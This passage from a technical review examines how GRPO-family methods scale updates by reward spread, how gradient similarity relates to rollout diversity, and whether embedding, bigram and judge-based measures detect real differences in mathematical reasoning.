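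Bay and Yearick go further and call σ "exactly the size of the training update". This is true only of a model with a single parameter that controls its success rate on one problem, where the contrast always equals 1. In a language model, the contrast is a vector with billions of entries, and its magnitude can differ from group to group. The size of the update is therefore the product of σ and the magnitude of the contrast.

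### What three training methods do with σ

Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") is a 2025 variant that subtracts the group mean from each reward but doesn't divide by σ, as in the Olmo 3 training mentioned earlier. Without the division, the contrast in step 2 keeps its σ² factor.

| Method | Treatment of σ | Update from a mixed group | Factor at 1 of 8 correct | Factor at 4 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
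| GRPO | divides by it | σ × contrast | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Dr. GRPO | doesn't divide | σ² × contrast | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| DAPO | divides by it and replaces groups where it is 0 | σ × contrast | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The relative weights of the groups matter, but their overall scale matters little because the learning rate can compensate for it. A group with one correct rollout in eight gets 66% as much weight as an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

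In the limit of very large groups, Dr. GRPO raises the success rate p itself, while GRPO raises 2 arcsin √p, which is steep near 0 and 1. Under GRPO, a small improvement therefore counts for more than twice as much at a success rate of 5% or 95% as at 50%. Dr. GRPO's developers regard this as a bias. Bay and Yearick estimated its size on Big-Math, the set of 215,608 problems behind their earlier figures. If groups were very large, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 13.9% of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO.

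They also simulated training at G = 8 on 6,000 artificial problems, each with one parameter of its own and a starting success rate drawn from Big-Math. The shift was smaller, from 14.3% to 17.0%, because many groups on extreme problems produced no update. After 150 steps, the quarter of problems that began hardest had an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. DAPO's filter was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation contains no language model, and progress on one problem can't help with another, so it tests the formula's arithmetic and provides little evidence about real training.

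### How often a group gives no update

If a model solves a problem with probability p and the rollouts are independent, all G are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1−p)^G. The zero-variance rate is the sum:

P(σ = 0) = p^G + (1−p)^G

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | essentially 0 |
| 0.20 or 0.80 | 17% | 2.8% | essentially 0 |
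| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

If the model solves a problem half the time, eight rollouts almost always include both outcomes, but if it solves the problem 5% of the time, two groups in three contain only failures and are wasted. The 44% rate on Big-Math at G = 8 comes from averaging this formula over the published success rates, many of which lie near 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick checked the rate without the formula, by drawing groups of eight from the 64 recorded attempts at each problem, and got 43%.

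Group size, G, also affects the average strength of the update. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives that average by assuming that the number of correct rollouts follows a binomial distribution and that the rollouts are random draws from the model's correct and incorrect solutions. Under these assumptions, G changes the average update only by changing the average σ.

For very large groups σ settles at √(p(1−p)). In smaller groups its average is lower, partly because zero-variance groups count as 0. Bay and Yearick's group-size law gives the G needed to come within a fraction ε of the large-group value:

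G ≈ 1 / (8 × ε × p(1−p))

With ε = 0.05, the law gives 10 rollouts at p = 0.5 and 53 at p = 0.05. The exact numbers are 11 and 69, because the approximation is poor when p is near 0 or 1. The usual group of eight reaches 93% of the large-group update at p = 0.5 and 54% at p = 0.05. With a fixed group size, hard problems therefore get the smallest share of the update that a larger group would give.

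### A ceiling on the gradient

Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) prove in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* that σ also limits the size of the update. If no rollout's gradient is longer than some constant M, then the average gradients of the correct and incorrect rollouts are each at most M long. The contrast is therefore at most 2M long, and the update at most 2Mσ. Jiang and colleagues write the limit as Mσ because their rewards of +1 and −1 double σ.

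Their proof covers clipping, which the exact formula leaves out. Clipping can only remove a rollout's contribution to the gradient, so it can't make the update exceed the limit. Their version omits the KL term, as many recent systems do.

A low σ guarantees a small update, but a high σ does not guarantee a large one, because the contrast vector can be short.

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, reached a similar result while looking for a way to divide a limited number of rollouts among problems. They assume that gradients fall into two clusters, with all above-average rollouts sharing roughly one gradient g⁺ and all the others sharing g⁻. Then

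size of update ≈ (sum of positive advantages / G) × length of (g⁺ − g⁻)

With right-or-wrong rewards, the first factor is σ, as in the example with three correct rollouts. The clusters are then unnecessary, because the averages s̄₊ and s̄₋ can replace g⁺ and g⁻. The assumption matters more when rewards have many possible values. Kim and colleagues show that the first factor is at most one half, which it reaches when half the rewards lie a fixed distance above the mean and half lie the same distance below.

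### Variety that the advantages ignore

When σ is zero, the update is zero however varied the texts are. In a group with both correct and incorrect rollouts, variety among the correct solutions does not increase their advantages. All correct rollouts in a group get the same advantage, so, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, GRPO does not favor any particular division of probability among correct solutions. Suppose a group contains three correct solutions, two that complete the square and one that uses calculus. Each gets an advantage of +1.29, so completing the square gets twice the total reinforcement of calculus because it came up twice.

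Semantic variety can therefore affect a GRPO update by changing how often a group contains both correct and incorrect rollouts, which is reflected in σ, or by changing the contrast between the two. The contrast depends on the content of the rollouts, so two groups with the same σ can produce updates of different sizes and directions.

### How variety could change the contrast

A little geometry shows which kind of variety would help. To keep it simple, suppose every rollout's gradient has length 1. Let a be the average cosine similarity between the gradients of two correct rollouts, b the same for two incorrect rollouts, and c the same for one of each. On average,

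(length of contrast)² = (a + b − 2c) + [(1−a)/k + (1−b)/(G−k)]

The first part is the systematic difference between right and wrong solutions, which remains however large the group is. The second part comes from chance in which solutions were sampled, and it shrinks as the group grows.

The table applies this to three invented groups of eight, each with four correct rollouts, so that σ is 0.5 in every case.

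| Group | Similarity within each outcome (a = b) | Similarity between outcomes (c) | Systematic part | Chance part | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies, four with a slip | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Varied, but not in a way related to correctness | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Right and wrong solutions differ from each other | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

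The second group's update is almost three times as large as the first's, but it is entirely due to chance, while the first group's smaller update is mostly systematic. One would expect the first group's result when solutions match word for word until one contains an error. The gradients from the shared text are the same on both sides of the subtraction and cancel, leaving only the contribution from the error and the text after it.

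The contrast grows as correct rollouts get farther from incorrect ones, but shrinks as rollouts within either group get farther apart. Distance within a group also makes more of the remaining contrast due to chance. Mean pairwise distance averages over all these pairs, so a higher score could go with either a stronger or a weaker update, even if embeddings reflected gradients perfectly.

### Measurements of gradient similarity

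Whether real rollouts behave like any of these invented groups is an empirical matter, and a few teams have measured it.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *BPPO*, sampled 16 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics. They computed each solution's gradient, kept only its largest 10 to 100,000 entries, and compared the cosine similarity between solutions to the same problem with the average between solutions to different problems. Two correct solutions to the same problem had much more similar gradients than solutions to different problems, and so did two incorrect ones. Pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution had low and negative similarity. This pattern held at all three sampling temperatures tested.

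This resembles the third group in the table and supports the two-cluster assumption. However, a gradient of the GRPO objective includes the advantage, which is positive for correct rollouts and negative for incorrect ones. If the team's gradients included it, the negative values would come partly from the advantage's sign rather than from differences in the reasoning. The strong similarity within each outcome would hold either way, because rollouts with the same outcome have advantages of the same sign.

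That similarity suggests that most rollouts in a group are redundant for training. Zhao and colleagues trained the same model on only the shortest correct and shortest incorrect solution from each group of 16, and it scored 76.5%, compared with 76.6% with full groups. On these easy problems, extra rollouts with the same outcome seem to add little beyond a better estimate of the advantage.

In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) took six problems that can be solved by several well-known methods and compared the gradient of each correct rollout with that of an expert's written solution. The average cosine was 0.45 for rollouts that used the expert's method and 0.13 for those that used another correct method. One problem asks for a product of coordinates in an equilateral triangle, which the expert solves by rotating complex numbers. Rollouts that did the same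 had a cosine of 0.52, while those that used distance formulas had a cosine of 0.11.

This is the best evidence so far that a difference in strategy shows up in the gradient, but it is limited. It covers only six problems and uses a proxy for the gradient taken from the network's last layer. The rollouts also came from a model being trained to score highly on this same measure. Solutions that share a method also share formulas and vocabulary, which could explain the gap. Zheng and colleagues argue from their theory that such surface features can't explain it, but a direct test would compare solutions that use the same method in different notation.

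In *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured gradients and embeddings together. They used eight solutions to each of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME to compare a model trained with GRPO to one trained to produce rollouts with dissimilar gradients.

| | GRPO | Trained for dissimilar gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of gradient features | 0.208 | 0.064 |
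| Pairs with negative gradient similarity | 5.9% | 28.1% |
| Average similarity of embeddings | 0.738 | 0.769 |

The second model's solutions had less similar gradients but slightly more similar embeddings. Liang and colleagues conclude that embeddings don't reliably indicate which rollouts would push the model in new directions. The result shows that gradient variety can rise without embedding variety. But it compares the averages of two models, one of which was trained on the quantity on the first line, so it doesn't show whether, among eight rollouts from one model, pairs with distant embeddings also tend to have distant gradients.

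Their gradient features also come from the last layer. The mapping from these features to the earlier layers' gradients differs between rollouts, so two rollouts with similar features can still have different full gradients.

None of these measurements tests the most important conjecture about semantic diversity, that among groups with the same σ, those with more spread-out embeddings produce a stronger or better-aimed contrast. The geometry gives reasons to doubt this for variety in general, but to take it more seriously for differences between right and wrong solutions.

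### Why a large update may not be useful

*SPEED-RL* (2025) uses the signal-to-noise ratio of a problem's gradient, which is the gradient's squared length divided by its variance across repeated samples. When this ratio is near zero, random variation is much larger than the signal, and a single training step of any size brings negligible improvement.

A high σ can be a sign that an update has a higher signal-to-noise ratio as well as a larger size. Suppose correct and incorrect gradients are equally scattered (a = b). The squared size of the update is σ² times the squared length of the contrast. By the formula for the contrast, the chance part of this is (1−a)/G for every mixed group, whether one rollout is correct or four, while the systematic part grows with σ². If the systematic contrast is the same, an evenly split group of eight therefore has about 2.3 times the signal-to-noise ratio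 of a group of eight with one correct rollout.

But σ reflects only differences in reward, which can come from luck. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a correct rollout's advantage is √(number wrong / number correct), so it doesn't depend on the rollout's reasoning. A lucky guess that is the only correct answer in a group of eight gets +2.65, the largest advantage possible for that group size.

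Questions with few possible answers are the extreme case. A model that guesses blindly on true-or-false questions is right half the time, and that success rate gives the highest expected σ, but the update has no reasoning to reinforce. Kim and colleagues removed yes-or-no questions from one of their training sets, though their stated reason was to make the set harder.

A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has far more room for improvement than one it solves 95% of the time, but at G = 8 both give σ = 0 in about two groups out of three. When σ is not zero, it is usually 0.33 for both. Reward spread therefore can't distinguish a problem that the model is about to learn from one that it has nearly finished learning.

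Kim and colleagues select problems for further sampling if their trial success rates are between 12.5% and 75%. The range extends closer to 0 than to 1 because, they reason, success rates tend to rise during training. A hard problem is therefore moving toward 50%, where outcomes vary most, while an easy one has already passed it. No such rule can help with a problem whose success rate is exactly zero, because no amount of sampling will produce a correct rollout.

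### Graded rewards

Partial credit can provide a signal from a group of failures. Liu and colleagues' *SCOPE-RL* method gives this credit through sub-questions. When fewer than half of a group's rollouts are correct, the model tries the problem again with a chain of easier questions before the main one. Half of the reward is spread over the sub-questions, and the model earns each share only if it has answered all the earlier ones correctly. It earns the other half only if every answer is right, including the main one.

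When a problem has four sub-questions, a rollout that gets only the first two right earns 0.25, and one that gets three right earns 0.375. If seven rollouts earn 0.25 and one earns 0.375, rewards vary within the group even though no rollout solved the problem.

The raw σ of this group is only 0.04, but the update isn't correspondingly small because GRPO divides by σ. The best rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same as if one rollout had been correct and seven wrong. Kim and colleagues' first factor, the sum of positive advantages divided by G, is 0.33 here and indicates the update's size better than σ does. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by σ, so the same small gap in rewards would produce a small update.

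Sub-question rewards, used with GRPO, raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across four mathematics and science benchmarks from 55.8% to 65.9%. When Liu and colleagues removed the sub-questions but kept the rest of the sampling procedure, accuracy was 56.9%, so the sub-questions account for most of the gain. They both break ties in reward and lead the model towards a solution, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

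Because of the same division, tie-breaking has a drawback. Any small difference in reward among otherwise equal rollouts, including one from a bonus for formatting or brevity, produces a full-strength update in a group that would have produced none.

The second stage of *SCOPE-RL* gives incorrect solutions no reward and uses a language model to grade the correct ones for useful steps, redundancy and length, so even a group of all-correct solutions can produce an update. Average accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 66.4%, while average solution length fell 16%, from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens.

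## Whether the measures detect real differences in reasoning

A diversity score can show that varied reasoning helps a model learn only if the score measures differences in reasoning. If it mostly measures differences in wording, researchers could miss a real effect or find one that isn't there. Two teams tested common measures in 2026, one on correct solutions and the other on wrong ones.

### What counts as a different approach

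Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, study approach-level diversity, the variety of strategies among correct solutions to one problem. They define two solutions as different approaches if the solutions differ meaningfully in mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), in how they set up the problem, or in viewpoint (such as coordinates or classical geometry). Differences in wording, notation, layout and level of detail don't count.

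Even with a definition, it can be hard to decide whether two solutions use different strategies. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted published solutions to 80 competition problems by strategy in *Beyond Accuracy*. One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes can be built from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one cube out. One strategy is to arrange all nine cubes and notice that different arrangements still give different towers when the last cube is removed, so there are 9!/(2!3!4!) = 1,260 towers. Another is to split the towers by the colour of the unused cube and add 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. A third solution uses generating functions, an algebraic technique for counting. Yang and colleagues classed it with the second because the algebra encodes the same three cases, but another mathematician might well have called it a separate strategy.

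### Checking the measures against people

Lee and colleagues collected human judgments on 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems from MATH, a large set of competition-style school problems. For each problem, they chose two pairs that they judged to share an approach and two that they judged not to. The 17 annotators were graduate students with degrees in engineering-related fields. Two of them independently labelled each pair "same approach" or "different approach", without seeing the researchers' labels.

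The two annotators agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs (80%), and the researchers settled the other 16. This agreement is only moderate, since random guessing would produce agreement on about half the pairs. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, where "approach" seems to be much less clearly defined.

Yang and colleagues report 93% agreement between human coders. They matched the coders' provisional labels for each problem before comparing which strategies each coder had marked, so disagreements over naming don't count. The two figures therefore aren't strictly comparable, but the higher one suggests that people can identify strategies fairly consistently when they work from a shared list for each problem.

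Lee and colleagues then compared the human labels with two standard measures, cosine distance between embeddings and bigram distance. Bigram distance is the share of two-word phrases in a pair of texts that appear in only one of them. Both measures gave some pairs with the same approach a large distance and some pairs with different approaches a small one.

In one example, solutions A and B both use the discriminant, the part of the quadratic formula that shows how many real roots an equation has, but they do the algebra differently. Solution C uses another method but shares much of B's notation. Both measures placed A and B farther apart than B and C.

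### Shared scaffolding

Lee and colleagues trace the mistakes to two causes. One is shared scaffolding, their term for material that nearly every correct solution to a problem contains whatever its approach, such as restated conditions, the same opening steps and the same answer format.

Each word in a solution is scored by the share of the correct solutions to that problem that contain it, and the solution's scaffolding score is the average of these shares over the whole text. Suppose a problem has four correct solutions and one of them is ten words long. If five of its words appear in all four solutions and the other five appear only in this one, its score is (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.25) / 10 ≈ 0.63.

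The median problem scored 61%, which means that most of the words an embedding model processes are common to most solutions. Not all of these shared words are setup, because words like "the" and "so" also count.

The researchers split the problems at the median for shared words and tested the measures on each half. Both measures were much worse at separating same-approach pairs from different-approach pairs in the half with more shared words. With 20 problems, each half has only about ten problems and 40 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

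### Paraphrase

The other cause is paraphrase. The equations y = mx + b and mx − y + b = 0 describe the same line. The first contains four two-symbol phrases and the second six, but they share only "+ b", so the bigram distance between them is 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89, close to the maximum of 1.

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of paraphrase by rewriting each solution without changing its approach. Light rewrites changed only local wording or notation, as in the line example. Heavier rewrites also changed the presentation, such as by making a wordy explanation compact. After even the light rewrites, pairs of solutions with the same approach were farther apart than pairs with different approaches. The heavier rewrites added little to this effect.

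The same-approach pairs were rewrites, while the different-approach pairs kept their original wording. The test therefore shows that rewording can change these distances more than a change of strategy does, but not that rollouts sampled from a single model differ that much in wording. The risk of measuring wording instead of strategy is greater when a training method rewards distance, because the model can earn the reward by varying its phrasing. Lee and colleagues found signs of this in their training runs.

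### A language model as judge

Eighty human-labelled pairs are too few to compare many measures, so Lee and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.2, sort the correct solutions to each problem into groups by approach. With the early prompts, it often split one approach into several because of differences in notation or checking steps. In the final prompt, the researchers listed differences to ignore and told the model to merge solutions in unclear cases. They developed this prompt on separate problems, so the 80 pairs were a fair test of the model's labels.

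The judge matched the human labels on 68 of the 80 pairs (85%). It matched 62 of the 64 pairs where the two annotators agreed, but only 6 of the 16 where they split and the researchers decided the label, which is slightly worse than guessing. The instruction to merge doubtful cases may partly explain this.

A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also agreed with the human labels on 85% of the pairs, but with a different pattern of errors. It matched 57 of the 64 clear pairs and 11 of the 16 disputed ones. Both judges seem reliable when the answer is clear, but their exact counts of approaches depend partly on how each handles borderline cases.

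Another experiment gives evidence that the differences between approaches are real and not just a product of labelling. The researchers had models solve problems by following prescribed approaches, then compared sets of solutions that covered one, two or four approaches. The sets were the same size and had the same average accuracy. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct produced eight solutions by one approach, at least one was correct 75.3% of the time, compared with 80.3% when the eight covered four approaches. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the figures were 61.7% and 70.4%.

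The gain from mixing approaches suggests that they differ in more than name, and that solutions using the same approach tend to succeed or fail together. The gain was smaller when GPT-4o-mini generated its own approaches, from 80.5% with one approach to 83.0% with four.

### Telling two approaches from three

Lee and colleagues used the judge's labels to calculate what they call concordance, the share of comparisons in which a measure gives the higher score to the more varied of two sets of solutions. A measure that ignores approach would score about 50%.

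The test needs problems that a model can solve in several ways. To find them, GPT-5.2 proposed four approaches to each problem, a 4-billion-parameter model tried each approach eight times, and GPT-5.2 checked that the successful ones were really distinct. The researchers kept problems with at least three working approaches and used 469 of them for evaluation. The test then had four steps:

1. Three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters each produced 32 solutions per problem.
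2. The judge grouped the correct solutions by approach.
3. The researchers drew two sets of four solutions, one with one more approach than the other, and divided each set as evenly as possible among its approaches.
4. They repeated the draw 500 times per problem and counted how often each measure ranked the two sets correctly.

Lee and colleagues tested five measures: bigram distance, a BLEU-based score, the cosine distance between embeddings, the share of distinct equations, and the step-by-step comparison developed by Ju and colleagues. All five did well at telling a set with one approach from a set with two, but much worse at telling two approaches from three, or three from four. Lee and colleagues conclude that these measures detect coarse differences in approach but not fine ones.

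Part of the drop comes from averaging. A set of four solutions contains six pairs, and the mean pairwise distance depends on how many of those pairs consist of solutions with different approaches.

| Comparison | Cross-approach pairs in the less varied set | Cross-approach pairs in the more varied set |
|---|---|---|
| One approach against two | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Two against three | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
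| Three against four | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Going from one approach to two adds four cross-approach pairs, and each further approach adds only one. Even a noisy measure that tracked approach fairly well would therefore do worse on the two finer comparisons. Errors by the judge would also lower every measure's score, probably more when there are more groups to confuse. The drop shows that the measures' signal is too weak to detect one more approach among several, though they may still respond to approach.

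On 150 problems that it could solve fairly often, the untrained Qwen2.5-3B used an average of about 2.3 approaches per problem in 16 correct solutions. A training group of eight rollouts would usually contain fewer, so distinguishing one approach from two probably matters most, which is also the distinction the measures detect best.

But solutions in a real group are unlikely to be split evenly between approaches, as they were in the test. If seven correct solutions use one approach and the eighth uses another, only 7 of the 28 pairs (25%) contain different approaches, compared with 67% in the one-against-two test. The measures would therefore have to detect a much weaker difference than they did in the test.

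### Better embeddings and other ways of averaging

These failures could come from a poor embedding model or a crude way of combining distances, so Lee and colleagues varied both. Cosine distance still got worse on the finer comparisons with four other embedding models, two for general text and two for code. Sets of six solutions gave the same pattern as sets of four. Phrases of three or four words worked less well than phrases of two. The same weakness appeared on OlympiadBench, a set of harder olympiad problems.

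They also tested the measures without averaging. They took one pair of solutions with the same approach and one pair with different approaches, and checked which pair each measure placed farther apart. Scores were about as good as in the one-against-two test and varied a lot from problem to problem. Embedding distance was the weakest measure on all three models, and simple bigram distance was the strongest on two of them. So the measures are noisy even for single pairs, and averaging differently wouldn't remove that noise.

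Results for step summaries conflict. Ju and colleagues found that their step-by-step measure picked out pairs with different strategies more often than full-text embeddings did, but Lee and colleagues found it no better than counting shared bigrams. The judges may explain some of the difference. Ju and colleagues used the same 14-billion-parameter model to write the summaries and to judge the chosen pairs, and gave it the summaries during judging, which could have favoured a measure based on them.

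That judge agreed with people on 78 of 100 pairs, but it called 13 of 50 same-strategy pairs different, a false-alarm rate of 26%. False alarms at that rate could account for nearly all of the 27% success rate that randomly chosen pairs had in the original test. Lee and colleagues used a judge that had no part in computing the measure, so their result is probably the fairer comparison.

Summaries may still help with very long solutions. Ju and colleagues found that, for solutions of up to several thousand tokens, nearly all distances between full-text embeddings fell between 0.00 and 0.04. For one problem, one solution used calculus and another treated the equation as a line touching a curve. Their embeddings were 0.016 apart, about the median for all pairs, but their distance on the step-by-step measure was in the top tenth.

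Both teams tested only off-the-shelf embedding models, so one trained on examples of solutions with the same or different approaches could do better. The judge's success on clear pairs shows that the text contains the information needed to tell approaches apart. Evaluating one trained model on 150 problems with this kind of judge costs about $7, which is cheap for a final check but expensive at every step of a training run.

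### Embeddings of wrong solutions

Liu and colleagues, who proposed error diversity, tested embeddings on solutions with different final answers. They sampled 32 solutions from Qwen3-8B for each of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME. For every problem with at least two different answers, they took one solution per answer, up to six, and compared the embeddings of the full texts in pairs. Of the 403 pairs mentioned earlier, 76% had a cosine similarity above 0.95.

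One of these problems describes an isosceles trapezoid with an area of 72 that has a circle of radius 3 inscribed in it. The parallel sides have lengths r and s, and the question asks for r² + s². It takes only a few steps:

1. The height of the trapezoid is the diameter of the circle, 6, so the area formula gives r + s = 24.
2. Because the circle touches all four sides, the two slanted sides also add up to 24, so each is 12 long.
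3. By Pythagoras, ((r − s)/2)² = 12² − 6² = 108, so (r − s)² = 432.
4. Then r² + s² = (24² + 432)/2 = 504.

Of the 32 solutions, 27 ended in the answer 504, one in 48 and another in 424. The cosine similarities among three solutions, one for each answer, were 0.997, 0.997 and 1.000, so their mean pairwise distance is 0.002, which makes them nearly identical by that measure. But if the three formed a training group, the reward standard deviation σ would be 0.47, and the wrong-answer entropy would be 0.69 nats, the highest possible for two wrong answers.

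Liu and colleagues argue from results like this that embeddings can't separate correct solutions from wrong ones, or one error from another. They also looked at 114 sets of three solutions, each containing one correct solution and two with different wrong answers. In 76 sets, even the least similar pair had a similarity of at least 0.95.

These figures are less conclusive than they look. The test used *bge-large-en-v1.5*, an embedding model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). According to its documentation, its similarity scores fall roughly between 0.6 and 1, and their order matters, not their absolute values. A threshold of 0.95 therefore means little without a comparison, and Liu and colleagues don't report the similarity of solutions that gave the same answer. If those pairs averaged 0.99, the embeddings would be detecting some of the difference.

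The model's 512-token limit is another problem, and might explain why solutions that answered 48 and 424 had a similarity of 1.000. The test may therefore reflect the truncation of long texts more than what embeddings can represent.

The evidence from Lee and colleagues doesn't share these weaknesses. Concordance depends only on which set a measure ranks higher, and one of the extra embedding models they tried accepts up to 8,192 tokens. But they compared only correct solutions, so a good test of embeddings on incorrect solutions is still missing.

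### Whether a shared answer means a shared mistake

Liu and colleagues also tested the assumption behind error diversity, that solutions with the same wrong answer usually make the same mistake. They used problems from six sets of competition questions, again with 32 solutions per problem. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to judge whether pairs of wrong solutions failed because of the same fundamental error.

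For 94% of the 127 problems that had enough wrong answers to compare, the judge found a shared error more often among pairs of solutions with the same wrong answer than among pairs with different wrong answers.

The 94% is a share of problems, not the chance that two solutions with the same wrong answer made the same mistake. A problem where the rates were 40% and 30% would count as much as one where they were 100% and 0%. The judge could also see the final answers, so matching answers might have inclined it to find matching errors. Liu and colleagues do not report checking this judge against human judgments.

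A comparison of wording, which does not rely on the judge, supports their conclusion. Solutions with the same wrong answer shared more three-word phrases than solutions with different wrong answers, both on the AIME and on the other competitions they tested. This also means that the text contains some trace of the mistake, even if that embedding model did not detect it.

The circle problem, with its wrong answers of 9, 41 and 0, shows the limits of telling errors apart by their final answers. Answers of 9 and 41 count as two different errors, but both rest on the same reasoning, that the solution had found the minimum distance and that only the minimum mattered. Answers of 0 count as one error, though some of those solutions started from the radius 9 and others from 41.

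Liu and colleagues suggest that signals from intermediate steps could separate such cases but would add a lot of computation. The method also needs someone to decide what counts as the same error in each new subject. They expect this to be difficult for open-ended writing, tasks that use several tools, and formal proofs.

### Opposite blind spots

Final answers and text distances fail on different pairs of rollouts.

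| Pair of rollouts | Final answers | Text-based distance |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct, different approaches | the same | positive, but shared setup can hide it |
| Both correct, same approach in other words | the same | can be larger than between two approaches |
| Both wrong, different mistakes | usually different | often close to zero in long solutions |
| One correct, one with a late slip | different | often close to zero in long solutions |

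All correct solutions to a problem have the same final answer, so an answer-based measure can't distinguish a group of rollouts that solved it in three ways from a group that solved it the same way eight times. Among wrong solutions, the final answer is a fairly good clue to the mistake and takes little compute to extract.

Answer-based measures miss differences in reasoning between rollouts that reach the same answer. This matters less for a single GRPO update, because every correct rollout in a group gets the same advantage anyway. It matters more for what the model can do afterwards, since solutions that follow several approaches are more likely to include a correct one. An answer-based measure could stay high while the model lost all but one of its approaches to a problem.

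Some problem sets allow more differences in reasoning than others. The filter that Lee and colleagues used found several workable approaches for 49% of OlympiadBench problems and 33% of MATH problems, but for only 9 of 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. The GSM8K figure is low partly because they dropped problems with short solutions before looking for different approaches. Even so, the measured semantic diversity of correct solutions to grade-school problems probably reflects mostly differences in phrasing.

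## Whether diversity in a group forecasts learning: correlational studies

A rough measure of differences in reasoning could still be useful if it predicted which problems a model will improve on or which groups will produce an update. Several teams have looked for such predictive value by checking what correlates with diversity.

### Error diversity and later improvement

Liu and colleagues, who proposed error diversity, make the most direct claim. They sampled 32 solutions from Qwen3-8B to each problem in six sets of competition questions: three years of the AIME, two years of the AMC (an easier American contest) and the February 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament. They measured error diversity as the number of distinct wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, rather than by entropy. Then they trained the model with DAPO for two passes over a separate set of about 17,000 problems,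 sampled 32 solutions again, and recorded whether the share of correct solutions had risen.

Liu and colleagues sorted the problems into quartiles by error diversity. The share of problems that improved rose with diversity, reaching about 80% in the most diverse quartile. The trend appeared both among all problems the untrained model sometimes got wrong and among those it got wrong all 32 times. They conclude that error diversity strongly predicts training success, because varied mistakes provide a richer learning signal.

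That explanation doesn't fit the experiment well, because the model never trained on these test problems. A richer signal would have to come from the groups sampled for the training problems, and the analysis didn't measure the diversity of those groups. At most, the analysis shows that error diversity marks the problems on which a model benefits from training on other problems.

The ratio also tends to be high for easy problems, and a nearly solved problem needs only one more correct solution to count as improved. A rise from 31 to 32 correct solutions counts as much as a rise from 0 to 32.

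Chance alone produces part of the trend. Even if training changed nothing and every problem kept the same true success rate, the number of correct solutions would still differ between two rounds of 32 samples. The table gives the probability, under this assumption, that the second round has more correct solutions than the first, for problems with at least one wrong solution in the first round.

| True success rate, before and after | Chance of counting as improved |
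|---|---|
| 2% | 30% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 98% | 63% |

The easy problem does best because it enters the analysis only if its first round included an error, and the second round will usually have fewer errors. In 72% of these cases the first round had exactly one error, which gives the maximum error diversity. Easy problems would therefore often fall in the top quartile and seem to improve even without learning. Real training adds to this effect, since a small gain in skill is enough to bring a nearly solved problem to 32 out of 32.

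The problems with no correct solution give the best support for the claim. All 32 solutions are wrong, so the ratio depends only on how many different wrong answers there are, and the upward trend still holds.

The support is still weak because there are few such problems. In a separate count covering four of the six competitions, Liu and colleagues found 64, and DAPO training led to at least one correct solution on 22 of them. Each quartile therefore probably contains around 20 problems, so a single problem moves the improvement rate by about 5 percentage points. The yes-or-no score is also noisy. A problem with a constant true success rate of 2% has a 52% chance of yielding no correct answers in the first 32 samples, and then a 48% chance of yielding at least one in the next 32.

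This suggests another reason why varied errors might correlate with later success. A model that gives the same wrong answer 32 times has probably settled on a misreading, while one that gives 20 different answers is spreading its probability widely, and some of it may fall on the correct answer. Error diversity would then be a sign that the success rate is small but not zero. Sampling several hundred solutions per problem before training, and comparing problems with equal success rates, would distinguish the two explanations, but Liu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

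### Action sequences in a household game

In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) tried to predict something narrower, whether a group's rewards would vary at all. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house where a model reads room descriptions and issues commands to find, clean, heat or move objects. A rollout can take 30 commands, each requiring a separate call to the model, and generating rollouts took about 95% of the training time. If researchers could recognise a zero-variance group partway through, they could stop it and save the remaining time.

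Zhai and Wang ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eight times on each of 100 tasks. All eight rollouts succeeded on 14 tasks and all eight failed on 25, so 39 groups had zero outcome variance. The other 61 included both successes and failures.

They measured diversity without embeddings, using the edit distance between lists of commands, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list into the other. They divided this by the length of the longer list to get a number between 0 and 1, then averaged over all 28 pairs to get the group's score. For example, two lists of ten commands that differ only in the fourth and ninth have a normalized distance of 0.2. Because the game accepts only a limited set of commands, this measure largely avoids the paraphrase problem that affects text-based measures.

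After 15 commands, the score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the variance of the final rewards, up from 0.25 after five commands. A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put the groups in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The AUROC after 15 commands was 0.77, so a randomly chosen mixed group had a higher score than a randomly chosen zero-variance group 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The choice of measure mattered little. After ten commands, five other ways of scoring disagreement among the rollouts gave correlations between 0.37 and 0.41, and edit distance gave 0.37.

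The forecast was much less reliable within individual types of task:

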